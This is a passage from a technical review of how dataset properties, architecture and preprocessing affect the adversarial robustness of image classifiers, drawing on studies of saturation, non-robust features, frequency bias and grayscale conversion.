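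Conversely, smoothing MNIST lowered robust accuracy after adversarial training. Smoothing blurs a digit by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, then keeps the larger of the original and blurred values at each pixel, which gives the strokes a grey halo. With standard training, a small convolutional network of the LeNet family reached at least 98.5% clean accuracy on every version. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3 was 98.1% on rounded digits, 95.1% on the originals, 89.6% on digits blurred over a 5-by-5 area and 83.1% on those blurred over an 8-by-8 area.

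The attacks used PGD with only 10 steps on the photographs and 40 on the digits. Gradient masking is a particular concern with saturated images, because a network that rounds its input barely responds to small changes, so its gradients can be close to zero. The certificate removes this concern for the network certified on rounded digits, but the photograph results have no such check.

Saturating photographs also doesn't defend against an attacker who can change them first. In the experiments, each altered dataset was treated as new data and attacked after the alteration. Suppose instead that an attacker changes a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52 in the original photograph. Saturation at level 16 then turns it into 0.83 instead of 0.19, which makes a barely visible change obvious.

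### Exposure and edges

Cameras and lighting can alter images in a similar way. Gamma correction, a common way to adjust exposure, replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. With γ = 0.6 a pixel of 0.5 brightens to 0.66, and with γ = 1.4 it darkens to 0.38. When Ding and colleagues applied five values of γ in this range to CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changed under standard training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely after adversarial training. Two sets of photographs of the same objects could therefore give different robustness figures just because their exposure differs.

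They also tested Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing, and a version of it that an edge detector reduced to outlines.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

Edge detection discards information, which explains why the outlines are harder to classify with standard training. But with a defense, robust accuracy is 21 points higher on the outlines than on the original clothing images. A dataset that is harder to classify is therefore not always harder to make robust, and an algorithm tested only on the outlines would look much better than the same algorithm tested on the clothing images.

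### What might explain the effect

Ding and colleagues tested four explanations. The first was that saturation gives the attacker less room. A pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which halves its range. These halvings multiply across thousands of pixels, so full saturation shrinks the volume of permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of about 2^2988. If that were why saturated images are more robust, letting the attacker use values below 0 and above 1 should remove their advantage, but it made almost no difference. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated photographs and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the originals. The largest drop was 2 points, on rounded digits.

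Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart. The authors measured this by averaging each image's ℓ2 distance to the nearest 10% of images from other classes, then averaging the lowest 10% of those values within each class. Robust accuracy generally rose with this distance. To test whether distance alone determines robust accuracy, they scaled the pixel values of the original and the rounded digits towards mid-grey until the distance matched that of the smoothed digits.

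| Distance between classes | Smoothed digits | Original digits, shrunk | Rounded digits, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Robust accuracy still differed by up to 9 points at the same distance. The rounding argument explains the last column. Even in the bottom row, black has become about 0.1 and white about 0.9, so a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel past 0.5. The gap between the two values each pixel can take protects these digits, and a distance between whole images does not measure that gap.

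Widening the digit network did not make up for the lower robustness on the most heavily smoothed digits. Across widths from an eighth of the usual value to four times that value, the best robust accuracy on these digits was 86.9%, slightly below the 87.1% that the narrowest network reached on the originals. On most versions of the dataset, robust accuracy levelled off at about the usual width.

More training images did not close the gap on the digits either, as robust accuracy stopped improving at about 27,000 images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was still rising with the full training set, so a shortage of data may be part of the problem there. Fully saturated photographs and rounded digits also responded differently to extra images, although both consist only of zeros and ones. The paper offers no definitive explanation. Rounding explains the robustness of the nearly black-and-white versions,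 but it doesn't predict how much robustness a photograph loses with each step towards grey.

### Contrast in undefended networks

All the robust accuracies so far come from adversarially trained networks. Pan and Zufelt instead used standard training, and for each dataset they retrained a network at half, normal and double contrast. On MNIST, the three networks had almost the same clean accuracy, between 97.97% and 98.44%. Under attack with a budget of 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points behind the others, and the double-contrast network was 2 to 4 points ahead of the normal one. Under FGSM at 16/255, the half-contrast network fell 33 points behind.

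As with the Fusion images, halving the contrast makes the same perturbation budget twice as large relative to the image's contrast, so part of this effect is due to a larger attack doing more damage.

That does not explain why extra contrast sometimes hurt. Higher contrast mostly helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in several cases with a budget of 16/255, doubling the contrast gave worse results than leaving the images unchanged. Pan and Zufelt suspect that too much contrast destroys features the network needs. Doubling can push pixel values past black or white, where they are cut off, so unlike halving, it cannot always be undone. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attacks left every undefended network below 5% accuracy, and Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion about contrast from those results.

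The two studies used different training methods, and both found that images with pixel values near the extremes are usually easier to defend. But these results come from deliberately changing the saturation or contrast of a dataset, and natural differences between datasets may not have similar effects.

### Natural and medical images across six networks

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared four datasets of everyday images (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and the house-number set SVHN) with seven datasets of medical scans, including brain MRI, chest X-rays and CT. They reduced every task to two classes and resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels. On each dataset they trained three ResNets (18, 34 and 50) and three VGG networks (13, 16 and 19), which are also convolutional but lack the ResNets' shortcut connections. The training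 sets had only 500 to 1,750 images.

They proposed a measure called label sharpness, which describes how similar two images can be while having different labels. Take 1,000 images with labels 0 and 1, and for every pair divide the difference between the labels by the distance between the images. Label sharpness is the largest result:

K = max over pairs j, k of |y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖

Pairs of images with the same label give 0, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. If that distance falls from 5 to 2, K rises from 0.2 to 0.5. K was typically about 2.5 times as high for medical images as for everyday ones. This makes sense because a small tumour can change a scan's label by altering only a few pixels.

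If images with different labels lie close together, a network that separates them has to change its answer over a short distance. Konz and Mazurowski formalize this in a theorem. With a large enough training set, the average change needed to fool a network has a lower limit proportional to 1/K, but the change needed for real networks could be well above that limit. They also assume that a well-trained network changes its answer about as steeply as the labels change. They derive this for genuine images and acknowledge in a footnote that their assumptions about steepness leave out adversarially altered ones.

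The experiments give the theory moderate support. The authors attacked each network with FGSM and recorded how much its loss rose. Across the datasets, the correlation between this rise and label sharpness was positive for every network and budget:

| Network | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
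| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, ranges from 59% for ResNet-18 at the smallest budget to 3% for ResNet-34 at the largest. The same measurements of the same datasets therefore predict the damage fairly well for one network and hardly at all for a similar one. FGSM may contribute to the spread if it misses more adversarial examples on some networks than on others.

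Eleven datasets in two groups are also weak evidence for a particular cause. Medical scans differ from everyday images in many ways, and any property that separates the two groups would show some correlation with vulnerability. Xiong and colleagues report a different explanation by Ma and colleagues, who studied networks pretrained on natural images. They suggest that networks designed for natural images are too complex for the simpler medical ones, and so fit noise in healthy parts of the scan. If so, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the network and the images, not from either alone.

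The shrunken digits are another reason to doubt label sharpness. Like the measure that Ding and colleagues found insufficient, label sharpness is based on distance between whole images. It also depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabelled scan could change it considerably.

### Properties that recur across studies

Xiong and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that they mostly agreed on the direction of each effect.

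| Property | Meaning | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | How many training images there are | Robust accuracy needs more images than clean accuracy does |
| Dimensionality | How many values describe an image | More values make attacks easier |
| Distribution | How the images are spread over the possible pixel values | Some distributions, such as near-binary ones, are easier to defend |
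| Density | How close images of one class are to each other | Closer is better |
| Separation | How far apart the classes are | Further is better |
| Concentration | How fast a set of misclassified images grows when every permitted change is added to it | Faster growth is worse |
| Label quality | Whether labels are correct and specific | Wrong or coarse labels are worse |
| Image frequency | How rapidly pixel values change across the picture | A varied mix in the training images is better |

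The dataset can affect how many training images a classifier needs to become robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when two classes follow overlapping Gaussian distributions, a linear classifier needs a fixed number of training images for good clean accuracy, but for equally good robust accuracy the number grows with the square root of the input dimension. Nonlinear classifiers show the same gap on Gaussian data, but not when the pixel values are binary. In experiments, MNIST, which is closer to the binary case, needed fewer images than CIFAR-10 for robust accuracy.

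The agreement is of limited help in explaining a particular dataset because most of the papers examine one property at a time, and changing one usually changes others. For example, reducing the number of values in an image can also bring the classes closer together, and saturation alters both the distribution and the separation between classes. Some properties also lack a standard measure. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers calculate the distance between classes in several ways that may not agree.

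The survey also could not have shown that architecture matters more, because it selected papers about data. The largest group it excluded, 44.2%, dealt with features, models or training algorithms. The survey leaves it to future research to determine whether the data or the model is the main cause of vulnerability in a given case.

### What follows about architecture

The saturation results show that changing the data alone can change robustness. Robust accuracy changed by 36 points while the layers, their sizes, the training method and the budget stayed the same. An experiment with one architecture cannot show whether architecture has a large or small effect. Pan and Zufelt used one network design for each dataset, and the main experiments of Ding and colleagues used one for all the digits and another for all the photographs.

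The additional runs on network size go a little further, since they combine every saturation level with three widths of the same residual network. These are some of the robust accuracies:

| Width factor | Level 1 | Level 2 (original) | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 16 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25.6% | 35.0% | 40.6% | 46.1% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 34.4% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 60.4% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
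| 4 | 33.0% | 43.2% | 51.7% | 64.0% | 79.4% | 79.7% |

Fully saturating the images adds 30 to 37 points of robust accuracy, depending on the network's width. Changing the width moves robust accuracy by about 10 points on the original images and 18 at level 4. The data have the larger effect here, but the comparison favours them because full saturation is a much more drastic change to a photograph than widening is to a network.

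Within this family of networks, the best width also depends on the images. The middle network has higher robust accuracy than the widest at all seven saturation levels up to 3, and the widest has higher robust accuracy at all seven levels from 4 upwards. The leads are at most 4 points, but the pattern is too regular to dismiss easily as chance. Overfitting probably explains part of it. On the original photographs, the widest network had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its training images and 43.2% on the test images, while the middle network had 50.4% and 45.5%.

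The network and its training may also affect robustness, according to some estimates of the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on a dataset. Xiong and colleagues describe studies that use concentration to estimate this limit. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Prescott and colleagues obtained limits well above what the best networks achieved, and suggested that factors other than concentration explained the difference. Zhang and Evans took account of uncertain labels and found a limit for CIFAR-10 closer to the results of existing networks, so the possible improvement over those networks depends on how the limit is estimated.

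## Do different architectures fail for the same reason in the data?

Ding and colleagues showed that altering a dataset can make a network much more robust, but they did not identify what attacks exploit in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation that could apply to any architecture. They argued that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well on new images but that a small change can reverse. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns these fragile patterns too, and an attacker can change them to cause a wrong prediction. In their appendix, Ilyas and colleagues go as far as calling vulnerability "mainly a property of the dataset".

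The hypothesis would also explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another trained separately, often with a different architecture. If both networks have learned the same fragile patterns, the same change to an image can mislead both.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish

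- a useful feature, for which the average of y·f(x) is above zero
- a robustly useful feature, for which the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image, that is, the average of [ min over permitted changes δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is positive
- a useful, non-robust feature, which predicts the label on clean images but not under attack.

In an invented example, two features are each a weighted sum of pixel values, and an attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. When the weights have length 1, the first feature has a standard deviation of 5 across the dataset, and the second, which picks up a much fainter pattern, has a standard deviation of 0.25. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1 divides its weights by its standard deviation, so the attacker can shift the first by 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 and the second by 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. If the average of y·f(x) is 0.6 for both,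 they are equally useful on clean images. Under attack, the averages fall to 0.5 and −1.4, so the fainter feature now points to the wrong class on average.

### Removing the fragile features

To test the hypothesis, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mostly lacks non-robust features:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they recorded the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, which are the features that its final layer combines into a decision.
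3. They took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same outputs.
4. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it now imitated.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of it is unrelated to the label. Only features that the robust network uses should still predict the class. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way from a network with standard training. They trained new networks on each set and tested them on the ordinary test images.

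| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

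The last two rows use the same kind of training, so the images must account for the difference between 48.20% and 0.82%. The paper reports the same pattern when the new network has a different architecture from the network used to rebuild the images, so the rebuilt images probably don't just encode that earlier network's weights.

The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from testing it on a different kind of image than it was trained on, since its robust accuracy on rebuilt test images was 62.49% at a budget of 0.25.

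Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that even this much robustness is real. They repeated the construction and found that the resulting network had limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. Ilyas and colleagues had run PGD for up to 2,500 steps, but with an ℓ2 budget. The difference in norm may explain part of the disagreement, because the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image of up to 1.74 in ℓ2 norm.

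The construction also depends on an adversarially trained network to select the features, so the rebuilt images carry over some of the effect of adversarial training. It does establish the narrower point made in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), that the rebuilt set is a counterexample to any claim that residual networks, or some other standard component, lead to vulnerability on every dataset.

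### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second construction keeps the fragile features and makes the visible ones useless or misleading. For example, the researchers used PGD to alter a photograph of a bird within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until a standard ResNet-50 classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did the same with every training image, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

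If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing from them about real cats and would do no better than guessing. The researchers made two versions of the set, one with each new label chosen at random and one with each class relabeled as the next in the list, so that every altered bird was labeled "cat". A network trained on the second version that relied on what a person sees would label real birds as cats and get nearly every test image wrong.

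| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With shifted labels, the CIFAR-10 network gave the true label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint alterations than on the visible objects. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the true label fell to 5.8% and the shifted label rose to 65.5%.

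The version with random labels is weaker evidence. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh pointed out that an attack towards "cat" can also slightly strengthen robust features of cats, and a new network could learn from those. He trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten features that were provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the set with random labels, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 6.81% after training on the set with shifted labels. Robust features explain some of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% with shifted labels.

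### Which architectures learn the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also used the set with shifted labels, made by attacking a ResNet-50, to compare five architectures. They trained each architecture on the set and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often.

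The hypothesis predicts this result, since an architecture that readily picks up the ResNet-50's fragile features should also be vulnerable to attacks on them. But five architectures are a small sample, and both measurements partly reflect how similar an architecture is to the ResNet-50.

The differences between the architectures also limit the hypothesis. All five learned from the same altered images, but some learned more than others. If the data alone determined which features a network uses, they would all have learned the same amount. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, writing that they did not mean to attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset and that some of the responsible features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

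### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. Ordinary PGD changes an image to lower the target network's loss for the wrong label. Nakkiran added a second aim, which was to keep ten other networks correct:

minimize L(f, x, wrong label) + average over the ten other networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

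All eleven networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran tested the resulting examples on a freshly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget was 2.5.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the attacked images, true labels | The same, shifted labels |
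|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on them learned to give the visible object its shifted label, and learned almost nothing about the true labels. These adversarial examples exploit something specific to one trained network.

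The rows for ordinary PGD also show that networks do not always prefer fragile features. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with an ℓ2 attack on a ResNet-50.

Nakkiran also built a dataset whose images have no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but by the end of training a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from memorizing wrong labels, which requires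 both a dataset with label errors and a network trained long enough to fit them.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the other causes would not eliminate the vulnerability. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because a new network could learn nothing from examples designed not to transfer. When they added his dataset to their comparison of five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

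Nakkiran's result is also evidence against the explanation that the new network simply copies the target network by learning from labels the target network would give. The labels in his dataset also match the target network's answers, yet a network trained on it does not behave like the target network on clean images.

His objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define another that has the same value on every real image but changes sharply when the image is altered slightly. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by the paper's definition, so having them doesn't distinguish one dataset from another. The experiments avoid this problem because they test whether a trained network can learn from the features, which the definition doesn't require.

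### Changing the method of learning

The networks above all learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They took images rebuilt from a standard network, as in the control above, and trained networks on them with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

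Across the four training methods, which include ordinary supervised training, the lowest of these ratios on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with a diffusion model. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

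Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a method of learning. But they extracted those features from a supervised network, which may have favoured supervised learning. The architecture also varied, with a ResNet-50 for supervised learning and a U-Net for the diffusion model. The features could therefore have failed to transfer because of the method, the architecture or both. The results do show that a pattern in the images can be very useful to one model and nearly useless to another.

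### Moving the useful patterns to other frequencies

Splitting images by frequency is another way to find out which patterns a network uses. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) measures the margin in each frequency band, meaning the ℓ2 length of the smallest change within that band that alters the network's prediction. A small margin means the network is sensitive to that band.

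On MNIST and ImageNet, networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. To test whether the networks caused this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the same architectures on the altered images. The margins largely swapped too, though not exactly. On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across the bands, so swapping had little visible effect.

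A DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, became insensitive to high frequencies when it was trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3 points. In the opposite test, a network trained on the original images was only 27.45% accurate on images without high frequencies.

The swap shows that a fixed preference of the network for low frequencies cannot explain the margins on MNIST and ImageNet. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue more broadly that these experiments rule out the architecture and the training algorithm as explanations. But the experiments changed only the data, so they do not determine the effect of the architecture.

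One of their own experiments shows how much depends on the learning process. They trained a fully connected network on artificial data that it could classify perfectly by either of two rules. One rule used a small difference along one direction, and the other a much larger, alternating pattern along another. When the size parameter of the small difference was below 0.2, the network used the large pattern. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the small difference, even though the large pattern was still in the data and allowed a far more robust classifier.

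### The frequencies that convolutions favour

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) kept the data fixed and changed the architecture. Most convolutional networks use small filters. A filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide band of frequencies, for the same mathematical reason that a very short sound has no exact pitch. The authors argue that this pushes the network towards high-frequency features.

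They tested this by hiding a faint signal in CIFAR-10 images that identified the class. The signal was in low, medium or high frequencies, and was present in both the training and test images for every network. The table gives the accuracies of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a hidden signal, these networks reached 36% to 41%.

| Architecture | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
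|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, the same across the image | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Small filters, different at each position | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Filters as wide as the image | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

All four architectures learned the low-frequency signal, but only the ordinary convolutional network made nearly full use of the other signals. This is direct evidence for the possibility Engstrom and colleagues left open, because a feature can predict the label perfectly and still be learned by only one kind of network.

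The adversarial perturbations followed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, those for ordinary convolutional networks contained more high-frequency change than those for the other architectures. The difference disappeared on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information. Convolution therefore makes a network more likely to use high-frequency features, but only if the images contain useful ones.

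Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them using attention, were also less vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. PGD still fooled every transformer on at least 99.7% of images, so in this test the architecture changed the kind of perturbation that worked but did not prevent the attack. These success rates are too close to 100% to show which architecture takes a larger perturbation to fool.

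Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared more networks in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then removed the high frequencies from the attacked and clean images and gradually restored them. With only low frequencies, the convolutional networks classified attacked and clean CIFAR-10 images about equally well, but they became less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones as higher frequencies returned. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images at low frequencies. The pattern was similar on the other datasets and under four attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

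The two families therefore fail in partly different ways on the same photographs. Attention may not be the only reason, because Ortega Caro and colleagues found that patch size also changes the frequencies of the perturbations. Training matters too. After Chen and colleagues adversarially trained two of the convolutional networks, low and middle frequencies began to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, as they had for the transformers.

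### What transfer can and cannot show

When an attack transfers between two networks, both are sensitive to some of the same changes. The experiment with shifted labels indicates that at least some of those changes involve patterns that help classify clean images. It is therefore hard to attribute every adversarial example to the quirks of one architecture.

Networks trained on the same images usually share a training method too, so the transfer experiments do not show that the data alone are responsible for shared failures. The networks in those experiments all learned from labels, and standard training did not penalize them for using fragile features. Adversarial training does, and on the original CIFAR-10 images it raised robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from zero to 70.90%. A shared failure could therefore come from fragile features in the images, from a training method that rewards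 their use, or from the combination. Testing networks that share only the data would help to separate these explanations. Li and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but they changed the architecture along with the training method.

A failure to transfer does not prove that the architecture is the cause either. Nakkiran's examples did not transfer even between networks that shared an architecture, data and training method and differed only in their random starting weights. Ordinary PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget also fooled a second such network only about half the time.

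Transfer also doesn't measure how robust each network is. Two networks can rely on the same fragile feature to different degrees, so that a change of 2/255 fools one while the other withstands anything below 6/255. An attack of 8/255 could transfer perfectly between them and hide that difference.

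## What do grayscale conversion and channel replication change?

In the transfer experiments, the attacker changed the pixel values that the network received. When images are preprocessed first, an attacker may only be able to change the original image. A short calculation can show how grayscale conversion and channel replication (copying one grey channel into three) affect an attack. Copying also affects which of the network's weights the images influence during training.

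### Before or after preprocessing

Most research assumes that the attacker alters the input after preprocessing. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) think it more realistic that the attacker alters it before preprocessing, for example through a compromised camera. When they put smoothing filters between the attacker and the network, all four attacks they tried, including FGSM, became much less effective. They conclude that attackers need to take the preprocessing into account.

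An attacker who ignores a preprocessing step can waste part of a perturbation on changes that the step removes. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who see only the label that a classifier returns. In one test, the classifier cropped each image from 256 by 256 pixels to the central 224 by 224. Attackers who did not know this needed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm 8% to 16% larger, because the cropping removed the part that fell on the border. Attackers who knew about the cropping needed perturbations about as small as they would have without it. A preprocessing step can therefore look like a defence just because the attacker is unaware of it. The calculations below assume an attacker who knows every step.

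The size of a perturbation budget also depends on the input scale at the point of attack. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, attacked three ImageNet networks after preprocessing, using PGD with a budget of 8. ResNet50 and VGG19 receive values on a scale that spans 255 units, so 8 is the usual small change. InceptionV3 receives values between −1 and 1, so the same budget let PGD replace the picture with noise. This noise fooled the other two networks every time, which could be mistaken for perfect transfer. When Lindqvist converted the budget to InceptionV3's scale (8/127.5, or about 0.063), the success rate fell to 19% on VGG19 and 14% on ResNet50.

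### How strong an attack is at each point

Suppose a preprocessing step is linear, meaning that each value it produces is a weighted sum of the values it receives. A matrix T describes the step, so an image x reaches the network as Tx. Let g be the gradient of the network's score with respect to the values the network receives. For a small change δ within a budget of ε,

- if the attacker acts after the step, the score changes by g · δ, which is at most ε × ‖g‖*
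- if the attacker acts before the step, the change reaches the network as Tδ, so the score changes by g · Tδ = (Tᵀg) · δ, which is at most ε × ‖Tᵀg‖*.

Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm, which gives the largest effect that a change of size 1 can have. It is the sum of the absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget, as in the four-pixel classifier, and the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 budget. The transpose Tᵀ adds up all the ways each original pixel value affects the score.

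Both limits are exact for a linear classifier, as long as no pixel value reaches the end of its range. For a neural network, they are approximations that hold for small changes.

### Converting colour to grey

A common form of grayscale conversion, the ITU-R 601 standard, replaces the three colour values of each pixel with a weighted sum:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

The grayscale weights add up to 1, so the conversion leaves an ℓ∞ budget unchanged. An attacker who raises all three colour channels by 0.03 raises the grey value by 0.03.

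Grayscale conversion shrinks an ℓ2 budget. It multiplies the length of a change by at most √(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²), or 0.67, so a colour change of length 0.5 becomes a grey change of length at most 0.33. To reach that maximum, the attacker has to put most of the change into green, the colour with the largest weight.

But the grey image has a third as many values, so the mean squared error (MSE) can rise by a factor of up to 3 × 0.67², or about 1.34. The conversion therefore leaves an attack unchanged in the ℓ∞ norm, weakens it in the ℓ2 norm and can strengthen it when measured by the MSE. We can't infer from these factors whether a network trained on grey images will be more robust, because that network learns different weights and so has a different gradient g.

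Grayscale conversion completely removes some adversarial changes to an image. For example, raising red by 0.1 and lowering green by 0.051 leaves the grey value the same. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that makes only such changes. It shifts colours between neighbouring positions without changing any pixel's brightness. The attack fooled a ResNet50 on 98.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images that remained after the researchers excluded 1,467 with too little colour.

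Converting the input to grey would undo this attack, but also makes clean images harder to classify. In Aydin and colleagues' tests, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on photographs from a 2017 attack competition. They don't mention retraining, so part of the loss may come from showing grey images to a network trained on colour ones.

### Networks trained on grey photographs

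Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained networks on grayscale images in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. Their ReColorAdv attack applies one smooth change of colour to the whole image, such as making every red pixel a little lighter. They thought grayscale conversion might help against it, because the attacker could then change only brightness.

They trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 in colour and in grey. With standard training, conversion lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 88.3%. Under attack, both networks were at most 5.9% accurate, which is too low for a useful comparison. The networks that they adversarially trained against ReColorAdv tell us more:

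| Attack | Trained on colour | Trained on grey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| ReColorAdv, limits set in red, green and blue | 43.5% | 40.8% |
| ReColorAdv, limits set in a scale closer to human vision | 45.8% | 38.9% |
| Separate change to each pixel value, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Small shifts in the positions of pixels | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| The last three combined | 0.2% | 0.2% |

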